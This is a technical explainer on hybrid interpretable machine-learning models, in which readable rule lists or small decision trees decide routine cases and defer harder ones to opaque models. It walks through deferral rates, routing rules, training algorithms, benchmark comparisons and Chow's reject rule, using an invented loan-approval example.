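# Routing hard cases to opaque models while transparent models handle the easy ones

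## The design and the terms needed to follow it

A hybrid interpretable model is a machine-learning system that divides its cases between two models. A simple model that a person can read in full, such as a short list of if-then rules, decides the routine cases. A model too large for anyone to follow in full, such as a neural network, decides the rest. Wang (2019), in *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute*, proposed the design for organisations that have already chosen the large model because it predicts better but still want to understand as many decisions as they can.

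Wang compares the arrangement to a hospital. A resident or nurse can diagnose a patient with textbook symptoms by matching them to documented descriptions. When the symptoms match none of these descriptions, the hospital calls in one or more experienced doctors. The comparison makes the design look slightly better than it is, since a specialist, unlike an opaque model, can give reasons afterwards.

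Take a lender (an invented one) with 10,000 loan applications to decide. Its rule list has three lines:

1. If the applicant missed two or more payments in the past year, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if the applicant has a steady income and uses less than 20% of the available credit, approve.
3. Otherwise, pass the application to the neural network.

The first two lines settle 8,000 applications and the network decides the other 2,000. An applicant refused under line 1 can learn the exact reason, and every applicant with two missed payments gets the same answer. *Partially Interpretable Models with Guarantees on Coverage and Accuracy* (Frost, Lipton and colleagues, 2024) calls an explanation sufficient if everyone it applies to gets the same decision. An approval under line 2 takes slightly longer to explain because the explanation must also include that line 1 did not apply. The lender has no sufficient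 explanation for the 2,000 applications that reach line 3.

### What counts as transparent, and how much of the system is

A transparent model is one whose full decision process a person can read and check. Wang's standard is that people understand "wholly and precisely how a decision is generated", which short rule lists and small decision trees meet. Size matters as much as form, because a person can hold a tree with 13 leaves (end points at which a tree gives its answer) in mind but not one with 1,000. Nobody has a sharp cut-off. *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (Heile, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example whose readable part has 13 leaves, and classes an earlier hybrid's tree, with 100 to 1,000 leaves, as complex.

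An opaque model, often called a "black box" in papers, is one whose decision process people cannot follow in full. Neural networks are the usual example. Large collections of decision trees are also opaque because, although a person could read any one tree, the prediction comes from adding up hundreds of them. A model can also be opaque because its owner keeps it secret. Wang and Lin (2019), in *Hybrid Predictive Model*, designed a training method that needs only the opaque model's outputs, partly so that a company could contribute a confidential model without revealing how it works.

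Software that explains an opaque model after the fact does not make it transparent in this sense. Such tools fit a simple approximation to the model's behaviour, often only near one case. Wang objects that the approximation is imperfect and that two tools can produce different explanations of the same prediction. The lender's rule list needs no such approximation, because its rules are both the explanation and the decision procedure.

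The word "transparent" has another meaning that can cause confusion. In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) call a model transparent if outsiders can see or reconstruct it. They want lenders to be able to give true reasons for refusals without exposing the whole model to copying. In their terms, the lender's rule list would be interpretable, but it would be transparent only if applicants could work out all of it. For hybrid models, the list counts as transparent if the people responsible for checking it can read it.

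The model that receives the cases the first model does not decide is the fallback. The deferral rate is the share of cases that go to the fallback, so the lender's is 2,000 out of 10,000, or 20%. The transparent share is the share that the transparent model decides, 80% here. Wang introduced this second number under the name "transparency" and defined it as the fraction of the data that the interpretable part processes:

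$$\text{transparency} = \frac{|D_\iota|}{|D|}$$

where $D$ is the whole set of cases and $D_\iota$ the subset that the interpretable model handles. A fully readable system scores one and a pure black box scores zero. The name is a bit unfortunate, because the number records how often the readable model is in use and not how readable it is. A list of 400 tangled rules that decided every application would score a perfect one. (Wang deals with this by counting rules separately in the training objective.)

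Frost and colleagues call the transparent share coverage, a term from research on models that may decline to answer. There, coverage is the share of cases a model answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026) measure the complement of coverage in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* and call it uncoverage.

With a single fallback, the two shares add up to one. A longer chain needs a rule for which cases count as deferred. Heile and colleagues put several small trees in a row, each of which can pass a case to the next, and count a case as deferred only if it reaches the black box at the end. If the lender put a second readable tree behind its rule list, and that tree settled 1,200 of the 2,000 leftover applications, the opaque model would decide 800. The transparent share would rise to 92%, although the rule list would still decide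 only 8,000 applications.

Both shares also depend on who applies. Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, point out that nobody can compute the true share, because nobody knows the exact distribution the cases come from. One can only count the observed cases on each side. If the lender expands into a town full of freelancers with irregular incomes, line 2 will fit a smaller share of applicants, and the deferral rate will rise even though no rule has changed. This is called a distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system handles in use and those it was trained or tuned on.

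### Three ways to route a case

The router decides which model handles each case. It can be a rule, a threshold on a score or a trained classifier, and the choice affects how much of the system a person can understand.

**The transparent model's own rules.** In the lender's system, the rule list does the routing, sending an application to the network when neither line 1 nor line 2 fits. Wang's version works the same way, with one set of rules for positive cases, another for negative cases and an "else" that invokes the black box. In a decision tree, some leaves are labelled "defer" instead of giving an answer. Wang and Lin also built a linear version, which compares a weighted sum of the applicant's features with two cut-offs. It answers yes above the upper one and no below the lower one, and sends everything in between to the opaque model. Schwartz and colleagues stress that with rules like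 these, the choice to defer is as readable as the decisions themselves. An applicant among the 2,000 can learn why the case went to the network, though not why the network refused the loan.

The same arrangement exists for language models. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) catalogues thirteen ways to couple a language model with a rule engine, a program that derives conclusions from explicit rules. In one of them, "Division by Competence", the rule engine decides the cases it can and passes the rest to the language model or to a person. It passes on a case when its rules produce "unknown" or a conflict, regardless of the language model's confidence.

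With a **confidence threshold**, the first model runs on every case and produces a score for how sure it is. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure. The system takes the highest probability the first model assigns to any answer and compares it with a threshold. If the probability is higher, the answer stands. If not, the next model runs and the process repeats until a model is confident enough or the last one has to answer. Such a sequence of models is called a cascade. Designers can set the threshold on a calibration set, which is a set of labelled cases kept out of training.

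How readable the deferral rule is depends on where the score comes from. Suppose the lender replaced its rule list with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum $s$ into a probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$, and deferred whenever the probability of repayment fell between 0.4 and 0.6. This is the same as deferring whenever $s$ lies between about −0.41 and 0.41, so the rule is again a pair of cut-offs, like Wang and Lin's. With few features, a person can work out by hand which applicants will be deferred. If the score comes from a neural network, "defer below 0.9" is still one line long, but reading it doesn't help anyone predict which applicants will be deferred.

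Some designs use a **separate classifier**, which looks at the case and picks a model before any model has answered. *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2023) does this for images. A "selector" takes in human-readable attributes of the picture and outputs a number. If the number is 0.5 or above, the picture goes to an interpretable model that justifies its answer with a logical formula. If it is below 0.5, the picture moves on to the next selector. Pictures that score below 0.5 on every selector go to an opaque network. Because the selectors are neural networks, a person can read how the interpretable model reached its answer but cannot fully follow why the picture was sent to that model.

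Frost and colleagues' sharper objection is that a separate classifier can spoil the transparent model's explanations. If the lender put one in front of its rule list, two applicants with two missed payments each could get different decisions. The classifier might send one to the rule list, which refuses her with line 1 as the reason, and the other to the network, which approves him. Line 1 was then not a sufficient reason for her refusal, since he met the same condition and got the loan. This cannot happen when the rules themselves determine the routing, because everyone who meets line 1 gets the decision on line 1.

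The language-model literature uses narrower terms. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) reserves "routing" for a single choice based on the query and uses "cascading" for systems that try a small model first and escalate if its answer looks poor. According to *RLCascadeRouter* (2026), a single-step router can pick from a broad pool of models but cannot change its choice after seeing the answer, while a conventional cascade can reconsider an answer but must try models in a fixed order.

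All three kinds of router have a routing boundary, which is the set of inputs at which a small change sends a case to a different model. For a steady earner with a clean payment record, the lender's boundary is at 20% credit use. Line 2 approves the loan at 19.9%, but at 20.1% the case goes to the network.

### Transparent is not the same as small

Much of the research on passing hard cases to a stronger model concerns a first model that needs little computation, but such a model is not necessarily readable. Jitkrittum and colleagues give the goal of a cascade as comparable accuracy with less computation on average. Moslem and Kelleher describe the aim of routing and cascading for language models similarly, as a better trade-off between performance and cost. A small language model can have a billion parameters or more, and people cannot follow its decision process any better than that of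 a large one. The router is often no more readable. The routers in Moslem and Kelleher's survey include language models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. If a small language model answered 80% of queries and passed on the rest, the deferral rate would be 20%, as for the lender, but the transparent share would be zero.

The two bodies of work are easy to run together because their mathematics is nearly identical. In both, the designer can look for the router that minimises

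$$\text{error of the whole system} + \text{price} \times \text{deferral rate}.$$

Jitkrittum and colleagues penalize use of the second model to account for its computation, while Schwartz and colleagues do so to account for the loss of a readable decision. Schwartz and colleagues note the formal similarity to learning to defer, in which a model learns when to leave a case to a human expert, but add that interpretability "plays no role" in that research.

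Results about when deferring is worthwhile can therefore carry over from low-compute first models to transparent ones, at least as a guide to what an ideal router would do. But the ideal router may be unreadable. A designer who wants readable routing has to search only among short rule lists or small trees, and may have to accept more errors or more deferrals. Findings about computing costs do not carry over, because a cascade that halves the computing bill does not make any decision easier to check.

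### The hope and the difficulty

Ferry and colleagues observe that not all cases in a dataset are hard to classify. They argue that the larger the transparent share, the more predictions people can understand and "possibly certify". This appeals to the lender because an auditor can read lines 1 and 2 in under a minute, see every fact about an applicant that those lines use, and know the grounds for 8,000 decisions. An auditor could not read a neural network this way, even with unlimited time.

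But the 2,000 remaining applications are the harder ones, not a random fifth of the total. Frost and colleagues describe their method as splitting the population into an easier subset, which gets both accuracy and explanations, and a harder one, where explanation is sacrificed for accuracy. The lender's network gets the applicants with thin credit files, irregular incomes or conflicting records. The lender can explain least to these applicants, who are also the most likely to dispute a refusal.

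This may also be a legal problem for loans. Zhong and colleagues cite the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and a 2022 statement by the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau that every applicant refused credit has a right to a specific explanation, no matter how complex the lender's algorithm is. Frost and colleagues accept that hybrids may be the wrong choice where regulators require explanations for everyone.

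A safety engineer would describe the difficulty using the safety-critical surface, which is everything whose failure could cause serious harm and which people must therefore either check or trust. People can check two short rules, but they have to trust the network. They also have to trust the router if it is a separate opaque classifier, and that classifier acts on all 10,000 applications. The deferral rate counts each application once, regardless of the loan's size or how likely the network is to get it wrong, so at a rate of 20% the network could account for a fifth of the lender's risk or nearly all of it.

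## Building a transparent model with an opaque fallback

The lender's rule list is short enough for a loan officer to have written it, but an algorithm usually learns such a list from past cases. The algorithm has to choose what answer each rule gives and, at the same time, which cases the rules cover. A list trained to be as accurate as possible on everybody would include rules for applicants whom the network handles better. A good list for a hybrid covers only the applicants on whom a few rules do about as well as the network.

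### Scoring a set of rules

Wang starts from an opaque model that somebody has already trained and leaves it unchanged. The training algorithm gives every candidate set of rules a score, and lower is better:

$$\text{score} = \text{error rate} + \theta_1 \times \text{complexity} - \theta_2 \times \text{transparent share}$$

The error rate is for the whole system, including the opaque model's mistakes on cases the rules don't cover. Complexity is the number of rules. Wang and Lin count conditions instead, so a rule with five conditions adds more complexity than a rule with one. The designer chooses the two weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$.

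Suppose the lender sets $\theta_1$ at 0.001 and $\theta_2$ at 0.05, and the algorithm considers a new rule that covers 500 of the 10,000 applicants. The rule loses 0.001 for added complexity and gains 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 for the extra transparent share. The net gain is 0.0015, equivalent to 15 mistakes in 10,000 applicants. So the rule improves the score if it makes fewer than 15 more mistakes on those 500 applicants than the network would.

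There are too many combinations of rules to try them all, so Wang's algorithm searches partly at random. It first collects candidate rules that match enough past cases to justify adding a rule. It starts with no rules, so the black box handles every case, and then adds or removes one rule at a time. About a third of the steps aim for fewer rules, a third for a larger share of cases handled by rules, and a third to correct a particular mistake. Early in the search, the algorithm often accepts steps that worsen the score, which helps it escape mediocre solutions, but it rarely does so later.

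The resulting system, a hybrid rule set, checks its positive rules first, then its negative rules, and calls the opaque model only if no rule matches. In Wang's heart disease example, one positive rule covers patients under 35 with a maximum heart rate of at least 178, and another covers patients with high cholesterol, an abnormal thallium scan and at least one affected vessel. The only negative rule covers patients over 40 whose chest pain is not of type 4. A 50-year-old can match both the cholesterol rule and the negative rule, and the system then predicts heart disease because the positive rules come first. The negative rule is therefore misleading on its own, since it applies only to patients who match neither positive rule.

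Wang measured what share of cases transparent rules could handle without lowering test accuracy. The opaque models were random forests, AdaBoost and XGBoost, which all combine many decision trees. The rules could handle 89 to 91% of cases for credit-card default and 65 to 82% for recidivism, but only 10 to 26% for hospital readmission of diabetes patients. None of these systems needed more than five rules.

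A transparent model can handle a large share of cases and still make only one kind of prediction. On a survey of juveniles exposed to violence, a single rule covered 78% of cases with no loss of accuracy. It predicts negative for juveniles who reported none of three things, such as having friends who had broken into a vehicle or building to steal. The system has no positive rules, so every positive prediction comes from the opaque model.

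Transparency can also come with lower accuracy. In a test on 51,228 medical crowdfunding campaigns, a neural network that used the first week of activity predicted with 96% accuracy which campaigns would fail. Wang restricted the rules to facts known at launch, and a hybrid that decided 82% of cases by rule was 77% accurate. Much of that drop probably comes from the missing information rather than the rules' simplicity. One rule predicts failure for every campaign launched before the 18th of the month, which looks more like a quirk of the data than a fact about fundraising. Another predicts failure for certain campaigns launched before the 6th, all of which the first rule already covers. The training objective didn't exclude either rule, but a reader can quickly spot both problems, and could not have spotted the same quirk inside the neural network.

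### Which model to train first

Wang's method lets the designer set a weight on the transparent share, but not the share directly. Ferry and colleagues found this awkward in practice. On Adult Income, a set of US census records, the share jumped from zero to about half at one weight, and reruns with identical settings produced different shares because the search is random. A later method, Companion Rule List, returns several hybrids at once by cutting one rule list at different lengths, but it had a similar problem. In half of the runs on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal offenders in Florida, a user who wanted a share of at least 50% had to accept about 75%.

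A hard minimum on the share avoids this. It can also find solutions that no penalty for deferring can. Schwartz and colleagues built a seven-case dataset in which one optimal trade-off between errors and deferrals is not the best solution under any penalty. In their experiments on real data, it made little difference whether they used a penalty or a minimum.

Ferry and colleagues put such a minimum into an algorithm they call HybridCORELS. It extends CORELS, an existing algorithm that finds the best possible rule list and proves that it is the best. CORELS starts from an empty list and branches, adding one rule at the end each time. For every partial list it works out the lowest score that any longer version could reach:

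- The mistakes that the existing rules make will remain, whatever comes after them.
- Some further mistakes are unavoidable, because two past cases with identical recorded features had different outcomes and no model can get both right.
- Any longer list has to pay for at least one more rule.

If this lowest possible score is worse than the best list so far, CORELS discards the whole branch without searching it. HybridCORELS does the same with a modified score, and it accepts a list only if the list covers the required share of the training cases. The proof of optimality applies only to the training data and to a fixed set of candidate rules (at most 300 in the experiments, each with one or two conditions). It also holds only if the search finishes, and the experiments allowed an hour for that.

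The algorithm comes in two versions, which differ in which model they train first.

When the opaque model is built first, as in Wang's method, its answers are available for choosing the rules. The algorithm can place a rule exactly where the opaque model goes wrong and correct the error. An organisation can also keep an opaque model it already owns.

When the algorithm builds the transparent model first, it picks rules on the assumption that the opaque model will get everything else right, apart from unavoidable mistakes. No extra rule can improve on such a fallback, so the algorithm adds rules only until they cover the minimum share of cases. The opaque model then trains with extra emphasis on the cases it will receive. It cannot correct the rules' mistakes, because those cases never reach it.

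Ferry and colleagues train the opaque model on all the cases but give the leftover ones $e^{\alpha}$ times the weight of the others. If the model trained only on the leftover cases, it might have too few of them and overfit, learning accidents of the training data that do not recur. At $\alpha = 1$ a mistake on a leftover case counts about 2.7 times as much as any other mistake, and at $\alpha = 2$ about 7.4 times. With AdaBoost as the opaque model, $\alpha = 2$ improved accuracy on the leftover cases in 93% of the experiments. However, the largest gain at any setting was 2.3 percentage points, and a large $\alpha$ sometimes did harm when there were few leftover cases.

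On Adult Income and a larger census dataset about employment, both versions used the transparent model for about 70% of cases without losing accuracy compared with the opaque model alone. One of the employment systems decides 73% of cases with four rules. The second rule predicts that a husband or wife with no disability has a job.

Guaranteeing the best list takes a lot of computing time, since the number of possible lists grows rapidly with the number of candidate rules. Frost and colleagues accept a weaker guarantee in exchange for an efficient algorithm. If the best decision list has $k$ rules, covers a share $c$ of the population and makes $b$ mistakes, their algorithm finds one that has at most $4k$ rules, covers at least $c/2$ of the population and makes at most $4b$ mistakes. For example, if the best list has 3 rules, covers 80% of applicants and makes 50 mistakes, the algorithm's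 list will have at most 12 rules, cover at least 40% of applicants and make at most 200 mistakes. These are worst-case limits, and typical results should be better, but a lender who needed to cover a particular share of applicants would still have to measure the list's coverage.

### Is there a best transparent share?

Ferry and colleagues also asked whether theory can tell a designer what share to aim for. They assume that some hybrid classifies every case perfectly and that the region for the transparent model is known in advance. Let $M$ be the number of training cases and $C$ the transparent share. Let $|H_s|$ and $|H_c|$ be the numbers of different simple and complex models that training could produce. The probability that the trained hybrid has a true error rate above $\epsilon$ is then at most

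$$(1-|H_c|)\,C^M + (1-|H_s|)(1-C)^M + |H_c|\big((1-C)e^{-\epsilon}+C\big)^M + |H_s|\big(Ce^{-\epsilon}+1-C\big)^M.$$

The formula reflects that each model learns only from its own part of the data. If the transparent share is very high, the complex, opaque model has few cases to learn from and a huge number of ways to fit them by accident. If the share is very low, the transparent model has too few cases. The bound is lowest somewhere between the two, at what Ferry and colleagues call the "sweet spot". In their worked example, a more complex opaque model moves the sweet spot towards a lower transparent share, and more training data moves it towards a higher one.

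They advise practitioners to treat the exact values with caution. The bound is loose because the proof adds up the failure probabilities of all possible models as if the failures never overlapped. It is also trivial at both ends. At $C = 0$ it becomes $1 + |H_c|e^{-\epsilon M}$, which is greater than one and so places no limit on a probability.

The sweet spot also only compares hybrids with each other, and gives no reason to expect any of them to beat a pure black box. Under the same assumptions, the textbook bound for a complex model on its own is $a = |H_c|e^{-\epsilon M}$. The hybrid's bound is always larger than $C^M + a(1-C^M)$, which is at least $a$ when $a \leq 1$. The textbook bound is informative only in that range, and there the opaque model alone has a better guarantee than a hybrid with any share.

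In the experiment supporting that claim, hybrids with the transparent model trained first were consistently more accurate on COMPAS than the opaque model alone when the transparent model handled an intermediate share of cases. One such hybrid decides 43% of cases with three rules about age and prior offences and gets 68.1% right overall. The effect is real but probably small, because very different models score within about a point of each other on COMPAS. On the two census datasets, accuracy stayed roughly flat up to a share of 70%, with no clear peak. It therefore makes sense for a designer to try a range of shares and measure the accuracy of each.

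### Trees whose leaves can defer

A leaf of a decision tree should defer if that gives a lower total loss than answering. Take a leaf that receives 400 of the lender's past applicants, 340 of whom repaid. If the leaf approves them all, it makes 60 mistakes. Suppose the network makes 30 mistakes on the same people, and the designer sets a penalty of 0.05 mistakes per deferral. Deferring then gives a loss of 30 + 400 × 0.05 = 50, which is less than 60, so the leaf should defer. With a penalty of 0.1, the loss would be 70, and the leaf should answer.

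Schwartz and colleagues applied this test to ordinary trees. They used the standard CART algorithm to grow a tree without any information about the opaque model, then relabelled the leaves. This was their baseline for two more elaborate algorithms that take deferral into account while building the tree. Over 15 real datasets, the three methods were within 0.6 percentage points of each other on average. The elaborate methods did clearly better on an artificial dataset where the opaque model was much more accurate in some regions than in others. This makes sense because a tree grown without information about the opaque model can't fit its boundaries to the regions where that model is strong, a limitation that hardly matters if the opaque model is about equally good everywhere.

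Heile and colleagues go further with their Multistage Defer Trees, which use several small trees in a row. Each tree $T$ minimises

$$\tau\,(|T|-1) + \sum_i w_i\big(\mathbb{1}[\text{case } i \text{ gets a wrong answer}] + \eta\,\mathbb{1}[T \text{ defers case } i]\big).$$

$|T|$ is the number of leaves, so $|T|-1$ is the number of splits, and $\tau$ is the penalty for each split. $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The weights $w_i$ start at 1. Deferring is worthwhile only if the fallback lowers the error rate on the cases it receives by at least the deferral penalty $\eta$. At $\eta = 0.1$, the fallback has to prevent at least one mistake for every ten cases it receives.

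The penalty $\eta$ strongly affects how often the system defers. On Churn, a dataset about customers who leave a company, Heile and colleagues varied $\eta$ while keeping the penalty per split fixed. At $\eta = 0.01$ the system deferred every customer to XGBoost and got 95.7% right. At 0.1 it deferred 9% and got 95.9% right, and at 0.3 it deferred nobody and got 94.8% right.

If the first tree is optimal, adding splits to it cannot help, but adding a second tree can. Suppose a leaf defers 300 cases at $\eta = 0.05$, and each split is penalized as much as 5 mistakes. Answering these cases within the tree would remove a deferral penalty of 15, which equals the penalty for three splits. If two splits had been enough to match the fallback on these cases, the optimal tree would already contain them. A second tree works on all the deferred cases together, so one of its splits applies to every case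 that the first tree passed on. To get the same effect, the first tree would need a copy of that split under each deferring leaf, and each copy would add a penalty.

Training alternates between the two kinds of model:

1. Train a temporary fallback, such as XGBoost, on the weighted cases.
2. Train a tree that can defer to this fallback.
3. Find the cases that every tree so far has deferred. If there are fewer than before, keep the new tree.
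4. Raise the relative weight of cases in or near the deferred region, and start again.

The procedure ends when the deferred set is empty or stops shrinking, or after a maximum number of trees (six in the experiments). A final fallback then trains on the last set of weights.

An example on bike rentals uses two trees with 13 leaves in total. Two leaves of the first tree defer to the second, and three leaves of the second defer to XGBoost. Heile and colleagues prove that the readable part of any such system is equivalent to a rule list with one rule for each leaf that doesn't defer, and that no rule needs more conditions than the depth of a single tree.

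### Keeping the fallback from overfitting

Training can go wrong when the opaque model memorises part of its training data and so looks nearly perfect there. A small tree cannot match that performance, so it defers exactly those cases. The memorised answers fail on new cases, so deferring them brings no benefit. Heile and colleagues found error rates on new cases more than ten times as high in the deferred region as outside it, though part of that difference is because the deferred cases are harder.

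If each new fallback trained on the deferred cases alone, it would have less and less data and would overfit more. So, like Ferry and colleagues, they keep the other cases at a reduced weight. The weight here depends on how far a case is from the deferred region:

$$w_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if case } i \text{ is deferred} \\ (1-\mu)(1+d_i)^{-\gamma} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The distance $d_i$ is the smallest total change to the case's features that would get it deferred. Changes are measured in ranks, so moving past 10% of the other cases on one feature counts as 0.1. With $\mu = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 2$, an applicant whose credit use is just low enough to get an answer from the rules, at a distance of 0.1, has a weight of 0.8/1.1² ≈ 0.66. An applicant at a distance of 0.9 has a weight of 0.8/1.9² ≈ 0.22. The fallback learns mostly from deferred cases and their near neighbours,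 and a little from all the others. At $\gamma = 0$, distance has no effect and there are only two weights, as in HybridCORELS.

On ten datasets, the fallback trained with these weights was neither more nor less accurate on the deferred cases than the original XGBoost model, but it was smaller. On a dataset of phishing websites, for instance, the number of split decisions needed for one deferred case fell from about 4,070 to about 2,610, which is still far too many for a person to follow. Heile and colleagues also tried a more obvious remedy for memorisation, which is to train the trees against the fallback's predictions on cases outside its training data. This made accuracy slightly worse on most of the datasets they tested.

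### The comparison on 25 datasets

Heile and colleagues compared their system, which could defer at most 25% of cases, with XGBoost on 25 datasets. They also trained a single tree that could not defer. The table gives test accuracy, averaged over five random training/test splits, for eight datasets where the choice of model matters. The last column gives the share of cases the system deferred.

| Dataset | Single tree | Multistage Defer Trees | XGBoost | Deferred |
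|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 93.5% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 15% |
| California house prices | 88.9% | 91.0% | 91.0% | 21% |
| Phishing websites | 95.3% | 97.3% | 97.3% | 19% |
| Spam emails | 92.5% | 95.0% | 95.3% | 19% |
| Wine quality | 83.4% | 87.9% | 88.6% | 20% |
| Magic (telescope images) | 85.4% | 87.6% | 88.5% | 23% |
| Tic-tac-toe positions | 93.8% | 98.9% | 100% | 3% |
| Rl | 76.1% | 79.7% | 82.8% | 14% |

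On the first three datasets, the hybrid closes almost the whole gap between the tree and XGBoost. On Rl, a classification task from a public benchmark, it closes about half the gap and stays 3.1 points behind XGBoost. It deferred only 14% of cases there, although it was allowed to defer 25%, because Heile and colleagues picked the settings that did best on validation data, and those happened to defer less.

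With a deferral rate of about 40%, the system could come within two points of XGBoost on all 25 datasets. None of the earlier hybrids tested could do this without deferring most cases. Only one dataset, Rl, needed such a high rate. On the others, the system was already within two points at the 25% limit.

A two-point drop in accuracy can matter, though. On phishing websites, XGBoost makes 2.7 mistakes per hundred cases, and a system two points worse would make 4.7.

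### When the opaque model adds nothing

Cynthia Rudin, a co-author of the Multistage Defer Trees paper, has argued for years that people often use opaque models for no good reason. She considers it a myth that a model must give up accuracy to be interpretable. She and Joanna Radin made this case in a 2019 article that asked why people rely on black-box AI where a simpler model would do. The blog post *Not being able to say why you see a 2 doesn’t excuse* (2021) recounts that they had entered a competition that asked for explanations of a black box, and realised that a simple model could do the task without a black box. The post also acknowledges that simple models still lag in some areas.

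The 25 datasets offer a fair test of the claim, and they include the home-loan data from that competition, under the name Heloc. There the single tree got 70.5% right and XGBoost 71.2%, a difference well within the variation between random splits. On nine other datasets the single tree came within half a point of XGBoost or beat it:

- On credit-card default the scores were 82.0% for both.
- On Abalone, where the task is to tell the sex of a shellfish from its measurements, XGBoost led by 0.1 points.
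- On a survey of older people's visits to doctors, the tree led by 0.3 points.
- On Monk2, an artificial logic puzzle, both were perfect.

On eight datasets, however, the tree was more than two points behind, with gaps of 5.2 points on wine, 6.3 on tic-tac-toe and 6.6 on Rl. So the claim holds for a good part of these datasets and fails for about a third of them. Heile and colleagues, including Rudin, accept that a gap remains outside noisy domains. Where outcomes are partly random, as with loan defaults or repeat offences, a complex model has little extra structure to find. But noise can't fully explain the results, since Monk2 and tic-tac-toe both follow exact rules and the tree solved only one of them. The form of the rule seems to matter too. A winning position in tic-tac-toe can use any of eight lines, and a tree has to test for them one after another.

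A single tree may also be too large for a person to read. The trees in this comparison could be up to ten levels deep, which allows about a thousand leaves, although a penalty on splits kept them smaller.

The lesson for hybrids is to train a good transparent model alone before adding a fallback. Wang's three or four short rules could take over about 90% of the credit-card cases without losing accuracy. On the same dataset, Heile and colleagues' tree decided all the cases and came within 0.1 points of XGBoost. The other 10% therefore did not necessarily need an opaque model, since the share Wang's rules could handle depended on the rules as much as on the cases.

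The training procedure sometimes uses a fallback when none is needed. On Abalone, Monk2 and the doctor-visit survey, the selected systems correctly deferred no cases. But on credit-card default, COMPAS and a dataset of student results, they deferred between 5 and 12% of cases and were slightly less accurate than the tree alone. The differences are small enough to be due to chance. Even so, a designer who chose the hybrid would have sent those people's cases to an opaque model without improving accuracy.

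### Text and images

Nearly all of these experiments use tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of missed payments. Photographs have no such columns, so a rule about the brightness of one pixel is useless even though it is easy to read.

Text is somewhere in between, because words have meanings. Wang built a hybrid for Yelp reviews with two lists of words. If a review contains a word such as "amazing" or "delicious", the system calls it positive. Otherwise, if it contains a word such as "bland" or "horrible", the system calls it negative. A neural network handles the reviews that contain none of the listed words. The word lists decided 43% of reviews, and the hybrid was as accurate as the network alone. But the network was right only 76% of the time, which today's language models would surely beat, so the share of reviews that the lists could decide without reducing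 accuracy would probably be smaller now. The rules are completely readable, so their faults are easy to see. For example, the system checks for positive words first, so it calls "good food, slow service" positive.

For images, researchers usually add a step that turns the picture into concepts that people have named. A concept bottleneck model first uses a neural network to predict concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing or the shape of its bill, and then predicts the species from those concepts alone. The second step is meant to be interpretable, but Schwartz and colleagues point out that it is often another small neural network.

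A concept bottleneck model first identifies concepts in a photograph, then predicts the species from them. One design replaces the second step with a decision tree that can defer. If the concepts lead to an answering leaf, the system gives that leaf's species. If they lead to a deferring leaf, an opaque model classifies the original photograph instead. On CUB-200, a standard collection of bird photographs, a tree eight levels deep matched the accuracy of a concept bottleneck model whose second step had 60,000 parameters. The tree classified 57% of the photographs itself. Each of those classifications rests on at most eight yes-or-no tests, though the whole tree could have as many as 256 leaves.

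"Route, Interpret, Repeat", an image method by Ghosh and colleagues, starts from an opaque network that is already trained. It splits off an interpretable model for some of the pictures, trains a new network on the rest, and repeats the process on that network until the interpretable models cover as many pictures as the designer wants. The result is a mixture of experts, a set of models that each specialise in some of the cases. Like Schwartz and colleagues' Multistage Defer Trees, the method narrows the remaining cases at each step, but it uses neural networks rather than a readable tree to choose where each picture goes.

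In both systems, though, a neural network supplies the concepts, so it's doubtful whether the result still counts as transparent. It doesn't if a person must be able to read and check the full decision process, because a person can follow the steps from "hooked bill" to the species but not from the pixels to "hooked bill". The explanations are also weaker. If two birds both have red wings but the network detects the red on only one, they may get different answers, so "it has red wings" isn't a sufficient reason for either answer. The explanation would have to be "the network detected red wings". Such errors can also affect the routing, by sending a picture to the opaque model or keeping it from going there.

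The lender's rules also rely on a computer system that no applicant has inspected, and its record of "two missed payments" may be wrong. But the applicant can compare the record with bank statements and get it corrected. Whether concepts are acceptable inputs seems to depend on whether somebody can check and correct them too. This is easy with bird photographs, because anyone can see that the bill is not hooked, change the entry and follow the tree to a new answer. Yes-or-no concepts, as in the tree of Schwartz and colleagues, make this easier. A score such as 0.63 for "red wing" can contain information about the picture that has nothing to do with wings, and a person looking at the bird cannot tell whether 0.63 is right.

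So the 57% counts as transparent only for users who can and do check the concepts. The transparent share is zero in a system that sorts thousands of pictures an hour with nobody looking at them, because every decision depends on a network that nobody can follow.

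## How a model decides when not to answer

The lender's rule list defers whenever none of its rules fits. A model that computes an answer for every applicant needs another way to decide which answers to hold back. Researchers call this problem selective prediction, or classification with a reject option, and have studied it since at least the 1950s. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) looked for the best trade-off between a machine misreading a badly printed character and rejecting it.

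### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and abstaining costs $c$. If the most probable answer has probability $p$, answering costs $1-p$ on average, while abstaining always costs $c$. So the cheapest policy is to abstain whenever

$$1 - p > c.$$

With an abstention penalty of $c = 0.1$, the model abstains when $p$, the probability of the likelier answer, is below 0.9. Suppose the lender uses logistic regression to estimate each applicant's probability of repaying. At 0.95, approving has an expected loss of 0.05, so the model approves. At 0.04, refusing has an expected loss of 0.04, so it refuses. At 0.8, even approving, the better answer, has an expected loss of 0.2, so the model abstains. It therefore defers every applicant whose estimated probability is between 0.1 and 0.9. If $c$ were 0.5 or more, the model would never abstain, because the likelier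 of two answers always has a probability of at least 0.5.

The two kinds of mistake rarely cost the same. If a bad loan costs 1 and a wrongful refusal only 0.2, the model still approves when the probability of default is at most 0.1. But it now refuses from 0.5 upwards, because a refusal there has an expected cost of at most 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

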